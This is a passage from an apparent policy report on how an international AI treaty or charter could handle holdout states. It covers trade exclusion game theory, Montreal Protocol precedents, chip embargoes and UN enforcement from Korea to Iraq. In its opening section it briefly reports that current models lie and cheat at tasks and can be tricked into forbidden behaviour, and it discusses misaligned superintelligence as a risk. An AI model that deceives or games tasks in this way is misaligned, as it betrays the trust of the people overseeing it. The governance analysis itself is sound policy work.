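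Their argument depends partly on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on course to solve it in time, and that the hardest problems may appear only when an AI is too capable for people to recover from a mistake. As evidence, they point out that users can still trick current models into forbidden behaviour, and that models lie and cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts. They say they are not giving a full defence of the claim. Other experts are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so most put the chance lower. If a holdout could align its AI, the danger would instead be that its government might dominate everyone else, which would be terrible,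 but other states might be able to bargain over it.

The other disputed claim is about how fast AI would improve. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can do AI research, it might improve itself to far beyond human ability within months or a few years. The first project to get there could then leave everyone else behind before they had time to respond. If progress were slower, several countries might reach similar levels at about the same time and deter one another, as nuclear powers do, so a leak would be dangerous but not fatal.

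Even without a sudden leap, AI would probably give members less warning than nuclear weapons did. Pakistan needed more than a decade to get from Bhutto's decision to a working bomb. Finke imagines a state outside an AI treaty that has been well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build. Finke therefore suggests letting members withdraw at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead. This assumes that they cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. A holdout could destroy the treaty before finishing its own AI if members left to race against it. India's test did not drive members out of the NPT, though it did spur on Pakistan, which had never joined.

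It would also be harder to know what a holdout was doing. Seismographs around the world detected the 1998 tests, but a training run causes no explosion for them to detect. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a finished model has no real nuclear equivalent. Khan's associates had to ship centrifuge parts in containers, and American and European officials intercepted one load on its way to Libya in 2003, whereas somebody could copy a stolen model onto a few hard drives. NPT members usually acted after a test, and waiting that long to act on superintelligence could easily be too late.

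These differences make a strong case for stopping a holdout's project early, but a weaker one for building a steward. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the steward would be as deadly as the holdout's AI, so MIRI wants neither. Supporters of a steward would have to believe that alignment is too hard for a hurried outsider but not for the charter's members. That could be true, since the members might have more time, more money and better researchers, but it is a much narrower claim, and supporters would need to show it before anything was built. If they were right and the steward worked, a holdout that built a rival some years later would face a more advanced AI, and its project might not be fatal.

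The NPT also required the strongest states to give up little. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. An earlier American plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in America's lead. A charter would resemble that plan more than the NPT, because it would require the leading AI powers to place a governing superintelligence above themselves. India is a reasonable guide to how the nuclear-armed middle power might behave. The NPT's holdouts are hardly a guide to how the leading AI power might behave, because the two superpowers wrote the treaty and were among its first members.

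A steward that only settled trade disputes or allocated river water could work without a few states. If all but four of the UN's members had joined its charter after half a century, the charter would be very successful, and there would be no need to use force against the other four.

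## Making membership worthwhile and refusal costly

Members of a charter would probably still want the last four states to join, or at least to stop building dangerous AI. Short of force, they could offer inducements, which are benefits for joining or for following some of the rules. They could also use exclusion, which means denying outsiders goods, markets or technology that members control. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used both, and every UN member has now joined it.

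### When exclusion becomes coercion

If the steward invents a malaria vaccine and the members share it only among themselves, a holdout loses nothing it had before. But if the members also stop selling wheat to a holdout that has bought it from them for fifty years, and promise to resume sales when it joins, they are coercing it. They are making the holdout worse off than it would be without the charter in order to change its decision.

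Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly distinguish preferential trade agreements from coercive ones. Members of a preferential agreement lower their tariffs on one another, which may incidentally take some business from outsiders. Members of a coercive agreement raise their tariffs on outsiders, deliberately harming them so that they will join.

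Comparing a holdout's position with its past does not settle every case. A garage that has always sold petrol to a customer may stop when he starts threatening to burn down the street. Members may likewise stop selling chips to a holdout that would use them to build an AI that endangers other countries, but this reasoning does not extend to wheat. The comparison can also favour the members too much. After twenty years under a steward, the members' hospitals, farms and banks might all run on its inventions. A country shut out of everything new would be no poorer than in 2026, but it might have no realistic choice except to join.

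The members' demands therefore matter as much as what they withhold. Members could justify demanding that a state that never accepted the charter stop training frontier AI, because people may defend themselves against a serious danger. That reason would not justify demanding that the state accept the steward's rulings on its courts. Using a ruinous embargo to force it to accept them would impose the steward's rule on people who had refused it, as an army would, but more slowly.

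### Why states stay out of treaties they like

There is no world government to make states join treaties or keep to them. A treaty that lasts must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The economist Scott Barrett worked out what this implies for pollution in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and the theory applies to any benefit that outsiders share without contributing.

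In an example with invented numbers, ten equal states can each give up building dangerous AI. A state that does so loses 5 but makes all ten states safer by 1. If all ten do it, each gains 10 in safety and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If none do, each gets 0. But if nine do, the tenth gains 9 and loses nothing. It would get only 5 by joining the treaty, so it stays out, even though it is better off with the treaty than without it.

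The other nine face the same temptation, so states leave until any further departure would end the treaty. At that point it has six members, and each gets 1. If one left, the remaining five would only break even, so they may as well give up, and the leaver would get nothing. This threat keeps the six together. A seventh state would get 2 by joining but already gets 6 by staying out. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that members of such a treaty punish a leaver by doing less themselves, which also hurts the remaining members. With the same costs and benefits, the stable treaty would still have only six members in a world of 190 states. This is a version of Barrett's well-known result that treaties of this kind achieve little when many countries share the problem.

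Now suppose each member imposes a trade loss of 0.6 on every outsider, and assume for now that members lose nothing by doing so. If *k* other states have joined, joining changes a state's position by 1 − 5 + 0.6*k*. The 1 is the extra safety from its own restraint, the 5 is what it gives up, and 0.6*k* is the trade loss it avoids. A state therefore gains by joining once seven others have joined.

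| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no trade loss | Payoff from staying out, with trade loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |

The trade loss leaves two stable outcomes, one in which every government joins and one in which none does. They all prefer the first, but a cautious government might not risk joining. If it thought every number of other members from zero to nine was equally likely, it would expect to lose 1.3 on average by joining.

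### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum-participation clause removes most of this risk by delaying a treaty's obligations until a stated number of countries have ratified. If the ten states set the number at seven, a government can ratify early without having to meet the obligations alone. Once the seventh ratifies, the other three start to lose trade and do better by joining.

The treaty has to require enough members before it takes effect. If it required only six, the four outsiders would each get 2.4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so membership would stay at six. But if the required number is too high, any state needed to reach it can hold up all the others. Requiring all ten would give every state a veto.

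Retaliation by outsiders makes the problem harder. If they impose the same 0.6 loss on each member, a country gains by joining only once eight others have joined. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, but he assumed that all countries would first agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that any country would keep such a promise.

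They also tested the idea with people playing the countries. In one version, a single player could force the whole group to link trade to the shared benefit. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players to reach the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted the link more often in the first version but succeeded more often in the second, which also left them better off overall. Laboratory players are not governments, but the result is a reason to agree on penalties before anyone imposes them.

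The example also depends on the ten states being equal. Suppose one is four times as large as the others. If it joins, it loses 20 through restraint, makes every state, including itself, safer by 4, and can impose a trade loss of 2.4 on each outsider. If it stays out, each small member can still impose a trade loss of only 0.6 on it. Even if all nine small states join, the large state would be 10.6 worse off by joining them (4 − 20 + 5.4), so it stays out.

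If the large state joins, a small state benefits from joining once three other small states are members, instead of seven. If the large state opposes the treaty, it can break up the treaty by refusing to trade with members. A small state gains 0.8 by joining when the other eight small states are members, but it would lose 1.6 if the large state stopped trading with it. The small states' best hope is to pay the large state for its restraint, which is worth 36 to the nine of them together, well over the 10.6 the large state needs.

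A clause that brings a treaty into effect after a set number of ratifications is a poor fit for AI, because forty ratifications without the United States or China might achieve very little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it along with 40 other states. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. A charter could similarly require ratification by states that hold most of the world's compute.

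Trade threats can sometimes move a very large state. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett describes how the European Union answered illegal American steel tariffs by preparing its own tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But Bush was only giving up some protection for one industry. A president who expected superintelligence to settle which country dominated the world would probably accept heavy trade losses rather than join the treaty.

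### What the Montreal Protocol's trade bans achieved

The Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosols, and other chemicals that destroy ozone. These chemicals do the same damage wherever anyone releases them, so a country that stayed out of the treaty could benefit from the repaired ozone layer and also take over the industries that members had banned.

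The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990, and all members had to stop exporting them to non-members by January 1993. Members also banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the Protocol's controls.

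South Korea is the best evidence that the bans mattered. It was making more of its own chemicals and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs even if none remained in them. Korea joined in 1992. In 1993 the members decided against that ban, after their experts found that CFCs used as solvents in making electronics would be undetectable in the finished goods, and that finding traces in other products would cost far more than it was worth.

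Barrett considers the trade restriction the main incentive to join, and writes that the members never had to impose it. The OECD's dates show that the bans did take effect, but so many countries joined in the following years that few remained outside for the bans to affect. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's joining made others more or less likely to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner found early members did lead others to join, and that the trade restriction was the reason, as the ten-state example predicts.

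The bans did not bring in China and India, which could make the chemicals themselves. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) points out that large producers outside the treaty might have formed a trading bloc and made it easier for others to stay out. China and India wanted money, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined soon afterwards and India followed in 1992.

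The OECD thinks it is impossible to say how much the bans, the money and the other incentives each contributed. The other incentives included a ten-year grace period, help with new technology, and countries' interest in protecting their own citizens' skin. The large producers probably joined because of the money, and the bans then left the other countries with little reason to stay out.

Paying countries to stop production also gave some of them a reason to produce more first. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one factory that made halons, the chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee changed its rules to prevent this and also refused to pay for converting or closing plants built after August 1995. But DeSombre notes that growing production had already given the big developing countries more power to demand money.

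AI would be a harder case than CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes some of the Montreal Protocol's success to clear science, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. But DuPont had stopped looking for new substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only when regulation looked likely, so a treaty can create a market for alternatives. A hospital or a car maker might be able to use weaker, specialised AI instead of superintelligence, but a government that wants military superiority would have no substitute.

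### What the AI proposals would offer outsiders

In 2023, before either MIRI's draft treaty or MacAskill's, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something close to the Montreal model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies, as meeting minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling those jurisdictions specialised chips. Like the abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, the import ban would be hard to enforce, because a drug or a car part carries no trace of the AI used to design it.

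The treaty proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team would rely more on chips. Countries outside it would get no advanced AI chips and none of the machinery for making them. Members would ban AI services from those countries, partly so that companies that ignored safety rules could not undercut companies that followed them. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and could be arrested for it even after moving abroad. If these measures failed, members could escalate as far as destroying hardware.

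Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring, which is expensive for a small economy. The United States and China would do most of the monitoring at first, when there would be the most outsiders to watch and the fewest members to share the work.

MacAskill's draft, published by Forethought, offers much more to states that stay out. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train an AI with more than 10^27 operations without permission, and has not attacked members, including by hacking. It could then buy limited access to the project's AI and trade in products that AI had helped to develop. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources. Only members could buy frontier chips. A country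 that lost its good standing would lose all these benefits and all AI-related trade.

States in good standing would also share 10 per cent of the project's equity, half split equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries shared it, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would own about 0.08 per cent of the project and receive about $760 million for every trillion dollars of profit. This would be an excellent deal for a poor country with no plans to train frontier AI.

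MacAskill's penalties depend on what a state does, whereas most of MIRI's depend on whether it has joined. Under MacAskill's terms, a state that never consented can stay out and keep its trade, giving up only the activity that endangers others. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted non-members that complied. MIRI's supporters could answer that a state outside the treaty has not agreed to inspections, so nobody can be sure that it has no secret project. This justifies requiring inspections in exchange for chips, but it hardly justifies denying translation software to a country with forty AI engineers.

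One of MacAskill's inducements is a promise by members to respect a country's sovereignty only while it stays in good standing. This is not really a gift, because the UN Charter already forbids them to attack another state over its AI policy, except in self-defence or under a Security Council mandate. The condition also carries an implied threat that they might not respect the country's sovereignty otherwise. The members could fix this by making the promise to every state and reserving the profits and AI access for those that comply.

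The draft also lets the members decide whether a country is in good standing, which takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent, so no country could lose its standing without American agreement. An outside panel, with some judges chosen by non-members, would be fairer and would make the offer easier to believe.

### How long denying chips would work

Chips are the strongest means of exclusion because so few companies can make them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants in Taiwan. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the special memory these chips use. China is trying to replicate every step, but its progress is slow. Chips also wear out and become obsolete,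 so a holdout that could not buy new ones would gradually lose the computing power it had.

Better algorithms work in the other direction, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a newer estimate, a factor of about six.

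Suppose a holdout can use only a thousandth of the computing that the leaders use for a training run. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the holdout could match today's best AI in about 3.9 years, because six to the power of 3.9 is roughly a thousand. At a threefold yearly gain, it would need about 6.3 years. Both estimates rest on data from before 2026, and progress may have sped up since. At a tenfold gain, it would need three years.

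| Holdout's share of the leaders' compute | Years to match today's frontier at 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| One thousandth | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| One ten-thousandth | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4 |

These figures assume that the holdout learns of every improvement as soon as the leaders do, that each improvement works as well on a small computer as on a huge one, and that the holdout's supply of chips stays constant. The first two assumptions favour the holdout. If most gains appear only at large scale, it would need much longer. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another discovery like that could unexpectedly take years off the time the holdout needs.

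By then the leaders would have advanced further, unless they had stopped. With the same algorithms as the holdout and a thousand times its computing power, they would still be 3.9 years ahead. That lead could last indefinitely, which would be enough if the danger is that the holdout will overtake the steward. But if any misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, the holdout only has to build one, and it would be dangerous even if it came second. Denying the holdout chips would then delay the danger by several years without removing it.

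The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. This is more plausible under MIRI's treaty than under a charter, because the treaty would also ban research into better algorithms, so the holdout would have to make the discoveries itself. Under a charter, the members running a steward would presumably want it to keep improving, and each improvement would be another secret that somebody could steal or sell.

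Exclusion also gives a holdout a reason to build its own supply chain. Nuclear suppliers restricted exports to India for more than thirty years, which slowed its nuclear power programme more than its weapons programme. An AI embargo might work better, since nobody outside the existing supply chain can easily make an advanced chip. It would be most useful if members used the delay to negotiate, learn how to align AI, or build defences.

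### What each holdout could ask for

The last state to join can often demand the most. In the ten-state example without trade losses, it gives up 4 by joining, and its restraint is worth 1 to each of the nine members, so any payment between 4 and 9 would leave everyone better off. With the trade loss, it would join without payment.

Superintelligence may require more complete participation than the example. Suppose that nobody is any safer unless all ten states hold back, and that each then gains 10 at a cost of 5. If the tenth state refused, the other nine would each lose 5 by holding back and would do better to give up. If it joined, each of them would gain 5, so they would pay up to 45 between them to bring it in. A holdout that believed in the danger would also gain 5 by joining, so its refusal would be a bluff. A holdout that thought the danger was imaginary would see only the cost of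 5, and would need at least that much to join. The other nine could not tell which kind of holdout they faced from its public statements, because both kinds would say the same things.

Members could limit such demands by publishing one formula for everybody, as MacAskill does with the equity pool, and by refusing to compensate anyone for data centres begun after a fixed date. These rules would be hard to keep to if the last state to join really could ruin the treaty, because its leaders would know that members would offer more if it refused.

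The chip-poor state has hardly any bargaining power unless the charter requires unanimity. The members want it only to avoid hosting somebody else's dangerous project and using a stolen model. MacAskill's terms would pay it for agreeing and cost the members little. Harsh exclusion would be hard to justify because it would punish people who endanger nobody. If the steward governed wider affairs, members could offer money or technology in return for better treatment of a persecuted minority. A general embargo would probably hurt the minority too.

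These tools would be most useful with the nuclear-armed middle power. It depends on imported chips, but has enough of its own that the members would gain from a deal. They could sell it supervised computing and promise not to attack it, in exchange for inspections of its large data centres and a halt to frontier training. It would not have to accept the steward's authority over anything else. India's nuclear exemption opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but let it keep its bombs. A similar deal might be worthless if it left the middle power with one uninspected military data centre. If the middle power refused a deal, the members would have to keep up the chip embargo even when they wanted its help with something else. The United States dropped its sanctions on India and Pakistan because it wanted that kind of help.

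A leading AI power could exclude the members in return. If the United States stayed out, the members would lose access to most of the world's chip designers, and many would lose their largest customer or their military protection. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling to American chip makers, and together with Japan and South Korea it could do serious damage. But these countries would also hurt their own companies, and as Barrett observes, punishments usually become less believable as they become more severe. China would be easier to cut off from advanced chips, but it is already working to do without foreign ones.

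A state that expected superintelligence to make it richer than everyone else combined would want control, not money, in return for joining. MacAskill's draft offers the United States control through a majority of the votes, and a charter might have to offer something similar to the United States and China together. Each concession would help the charter stop dangerous AI by bringing in the states most able to build it, but would also give Indonesia, Nigeria and the middle power a better reason to refuse.

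## Collective enforcement from Korea in 1950 to the Gulf War of 1991

If offers and embargoes both failed, some members of a charter would propose force. The United Nations has twice backed a major war to reverse an invasion, in Korea in 1950 and over Kuwait in 1991, and after the second it made Iraq disarm. North Korea did not belong to the UN, so the Korean War is a precedent for a group of states using force against a country outside their treaty, but only if that country has invaded its neighbour. Neither war was fought over a refusal to sign a treaty.

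### Collective security, alliances and self-defence

Under collective security, all members undertake to act together against any state that breaks the peace, including a fellow member. Members of an alliance make a narrower commitment. NATO's members, for example, have agreed to defend one another but have no such obligation to countries outside the alliance, and they usually know which enemy they are preparing for. Members of a collective security system cannot know in advance which state they will have to act against, and they may have to fight a friend to rescue a country they dislike.

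A country under attack may defend itself without any collective security system, and other countries may help if it asks them to. Article 51 of the UN Charter, in the chapter on enforcement (Chapter VII), preserves this right until the Security Council has done what is necessary to restore peace. Governments that help a victim in this way choose to do so, whereas under full collective security they would already have promised to help.

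Andreatta (1996), in *Collective Security*, separates a "maximalist" version, which would replace alliances and every other way of keeping the peace, from a "minimalist" one that works alongside them. The League of Nations came closest to attempting the maximalist version, but it failed to stop Japanese, Italian or German aggression in the 1930s. Walt (2025), in *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, argues that a system in which all the major powers renounce conquest and unite against anyone who attempts it "was never alive". The UN has sometimes managed the minimalist version.

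### The forces that nobody supplied

The UN's founders wanted it to be stronger than the League of Nations. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, the first idea was for American and Soviet bombers to fly together from bases around the world to crush aggressors.

The UN Charter kept part of this plan. Under Article 39, the Security Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade and communications. If it considers those inadequate, it may act with air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Members agree under Article 43 to provide troops when the Council calls for them, on terms each would settle in a separate agreement. The military chiefs of the five permanent members would direct these troops through a Military Staff Committee.

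In 1946 and 1947 the five permanent members tried to settle how large the force should be, but they never agreed. The United States wanted a much bigger force than the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union insisted that all five contribute equally. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books written during the Gulf War, no country had concluded an Article 43 agreement, and the committee had held only token meetings throughout the Cold War. No country has concluded an agreement since.

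The Council can therefore order all UN members to stop trading with an aggressor, but it can only ask them to volunteer troops. Even members have never fully consented to fight for the organization.

### Korea, 1950 to 1953

At the end of the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, until then a Japanese colony, along the 38th parallel. By 1948 each half had a government that claimed the whole country. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Council met that day and, in *Security Council resolution 82 (1950)*, determined that the attack was a breach of the peace and called on the North to withdraw.

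The Soviet Union could have vetoed this resolution but had been boycotting the Council since January. It was protesting because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war to the Communists in 1949 and moving to Taipei. Kissinger (1994), in *Diplomacy*, concludes that the UN could act in Korea only because of this boycott.

The votes were also very close. On 27 June the Council recommended in Resolution 83 that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. Seven of the Council's 11 members voted in favour, Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part, according to the official text published with the *Resolution of 7 July 1950*. Seven votes was the minimum needed to pass, and one of them came from the government in Taipei, which held China's seat. If the Communist government in Beijing had held that seat, it would almost certainly have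 vetoed the resolution.

Resolution 84, adopted on 7 July, also got exactly seven votes. The Council recommended that contributing states put their forces under an American command, asked the United States to choose the commander, and let that command fly the UN flag. It asked for reports "as appropriate" but kept no control over the fighting. President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council adopted Resolution 83.

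Neither Korea was a UN member. The Soviet Union had vetoed the South's application in 1949, and the Security Council had declined to take up the North's. By this report's definitions, North Korea was therefore an excluded state, not a holdout. Its exclusion gave it a grievance but no right to invade, because the ban on conquest did not depend on membership. The countries that helped the South could also justify their help as self-defence. Article 51 mentions only attacks on UN members, but it calls the right "inherent", and lawyers generally take it to cover every state. A charter's members could use the same reasoning to justify force against a holdout that attacked them, but not against one that had only declined to join.

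Sixteen countries sent combat troops, including Britain, Turkey, Canada, Ethiopia and Colombia. By its own count, the UN Command had about 933,000 troops when the fighting stopped, of whom 591,000 were South Korean and 302,000 American. The other 15 countries together supplied fewer than 40,000, so the United States provided almost nine in ten of the foreign troops.

By early October 1950 the UN forces had driven the North Koreans back across the 38th parallel. On 7 October the General Assembly recommended steps towards a single government for the whole of Korea, and the American-led army advanced towards the Chinese border instead of stopping at the parallel. China, which had warned that it would respond, sent troops into Korea that month and by January had pushed the UN forces back beyond Seoul. Communist China, like North Korea, was outside the UN, and the Assembly named it an aggressor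 in February 1951.

The Soviet delegate returned to the Council in August 1950 and could then block any further action there. The United States and its allies responded on 3 November with the Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution allows the General Assembly to take up a threat to the peace when a veto stops the Council from dealing with it. The Assembly may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but countries don't have to comply.

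The armistice of 27 July 1953 left the border close to where it had been before the war. By their governments' counts, 36,574 American personnel died in the theatre of war, as did about 138,000 South Korean soldiers and about 198,000 Chinese soldiers. Probably well over a million civilians died. The war had saved South Korea by the autumn of 1950, and much of the fighting after that came from trying to settle how all of Korea would be governed.

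### Hungary, Iran and Rhodesia

In November 1956 Soviet tanks crushed a revolution in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion, and the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Assembly demanded that Soviet forces leave, but they stayed. About 2,500 Hungarians died and 200,000 fled. No government seriously proposed going to war with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union over Hungary.

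That same week, Britain and France had vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire there too. The two countries complied, largely because the United States refused to support the falling pound. The Assembly had the same legal power in both cases, but a stronger country put pressure on the attackers only in the case of Egypt.

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Council called on both countries to stop using force, but it did not name Iraq as the aggressor or demand that it withdraw. The states that could have enforced a stronger resolution did not want to, so nobody had to veto one. Iran's revolutionary government was holding American diplomats hostage and had few allies. The war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly. The UN Secretary-General did not formally report that Iraq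 was responsible for starting the war until December 1991, after Iraq had also invaded Kuwait.

In December 1966 the Security Council imposed the first mandatory sanctions in the UN's history on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. In 1968 the Council extended the sanctions to almost all trade. South Africa ignored them, as did Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique. Even the United States imported Rhodesian chrome from 1972 to 1977, because Congress had passed a law allowing it. Rhodesia's economy grew in most years until the mid-1970s. The government gave way in 1979, after a guerrilla war, Mozambique's independence and pressure from South Africa had left it isolated.

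Two neighbours were enough to keep Rhodesia supplied for a decade, though those enforcing a chip embargo would have fewer suppliers to police. The Security Council also treated Rhodesia's denial of political rights to most of its people as a threat to international peace. Charter members could cite that decision in support of sanctions if the chip-poor state persecuted a minority. The decision would not support letting a steward run the country, and Britain, which was still legally responsible for Rhodesia, never sent an army to take over its government.

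### Kuwait, 1990 to 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon announced its annexation. On the day of the invasion, the Council demanded immediate withdrawal in Resolution 660, with no votes against. Four days later, it banned nearly all trade with Iraq in Resolution 661. The Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union did not protect Iraq, which it had long armed.

The United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia at once. The New York Review of Books describes this as a separate operation under Article 51, outside the Council's control, to deter an attack on the Saudis. Council members at first expected sanctions to force Iraq out, but thought the sanctions might take six months or more to have a serious effect. In early November the American government decided to send enough extra troops for an offensive. On 29 November the Council authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary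 means" unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)*, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

The vote permitted force but did not require anyone to use it, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the next day. It also departed from Chapter VII. The New York Review of Books observes that the Council never determined that sanctions were inadequate, which Article 42 treats as a condition of using force. The Council also did not set up its own command or designate an American one, although it had designated an American command in Korea. In Kissinger's view, the UN ratified what the United States had already decided to do.

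Not all the support was heartfelt. After Yemen voted no, an American official told its ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he had ever cast, and the United States cut off more than $70 million in aid. Hendrickson (1993), in *The Ethics of Collective Security*, argues that a large coalition is weak evidence of real agreement, since small countries may join to avoid offending a powerful partner. That point is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for rescuing Kuwait, because Iraq's invasion was clear aggression.

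By the Pentagon's count, the United States had about 540,000 troops in the region and more than 30 other countries had about 200,000 between them. Britain sent more than 40,000 and Egypt more than 30,000, and Saudi Arabia, France and Syria also sent ground forces. Germany and Japan sent no troops to fight but paid heavily. In all, foreign governments pledged about $54 billion towards the war's cost to the United States, which was about $61 billion.

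The coalition began bombing on 17 January and launched a ground attack on 24 February. Iraq's army collapsed within a hundred hours. Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths range from a few thousand to more than 50,000, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force suggested around 20,000.

President George H. W. Bush stopped the war once Iraq was out of Kuwait, avoiding the mistake of 1950. But this left Saddam Hussein in power, and that spring he killed tens of thousands of Iraqis who had risen against him.

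### How the Council disarmed Iraq

On 3 April 1991 the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). It is the nearest thing to a precedent for what a steward might do to a state with a dangerous AI project. Iraq had to accept the following:

- the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the factories for making them;
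- a full declaration of these items within 15 days, and urgent inspections both at the sites it declared and at any others the inspectors chose;
- a ban on developing nuclear weapons, with the IAEA taking custody of any material usable in them;
- monitoring afterwards, with no end date, to make sure that it did not start again.

Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council agreed that it had disarmed. The formal ceasefire would take effect only once Iraq had accepted all the terms. Iraq accepted them on 6 April, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* of UNSCOM, the special commission that the Council created to inspect everything except the nuclear programme.

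In Resolution 687, the Council ordered the destruction of Iraq's biological weapons, but even after winning a war it did not order Iraq to join the convention banning them. Iraq had signed the convention but never ratified it, and the resolution only "invites" it to do so. Iraq ratified it in June 1991. Charter members could do the same with a state that threatened them, by imposing limits on its data centres without making it accept the steward.

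Iraq differed from a holdout in two ways. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its secret nuclear work violated that treaty, and it was an aggressor. Article 75 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception to the pacta tertiis rule for aggressors, preserving any treaty obligation that arises from measures taken under the UN Charter in response to their aggression. The exception does not cover a holdout that has attacked nobody.

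Resolution 687 disarmed Iraq much more effectively than most people realised at the time. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme that its earlier inspections had missed. Iraq obstructed the inspectors throughout, and in September 1991 its soldiers held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents. Until 1995 Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological programme.

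The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for failing to co-operate. Sanctions continued until 2003 and did great harm to ordinary Iraqis, though the number of deaths they caused is disputed. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had not kept enough records to prove this, and nobody trusted its word because it had lied so often.

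A state that really had shut down its AI project could be in the same position. Deleting model weights leaves even less evidence than destroying shells, so treaty members would have to decide how long to keep punishing a country that might have nothing left to hide.

### What the two wars had in common

In both wars, the aggressor had sent an army across a border and had no nuclear weapons, no permanent member of the Security Council cast a veto, and the United States was willing to do most of the fighting.

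| Crisis | Invasion across a border? | Veto? | Leading power willing to fight for the victim? | Nuclear-armed target? | Outcome at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Yes | None, Soviet Union absent | United States | No | Council recommended force |
| Hungary, 1956 | Yes | Soviet Union | None | Yes | Assembly demanded withdrawal |
| Iran, 1980 | Yes | None | None | No | Council called for a ceasefire |
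| Kuwait, 1990 | Yes | None | United States | No | Council authorised force |
| Libya, 2011 | No | None | France, Britain and the United States | No | Council authorised force |
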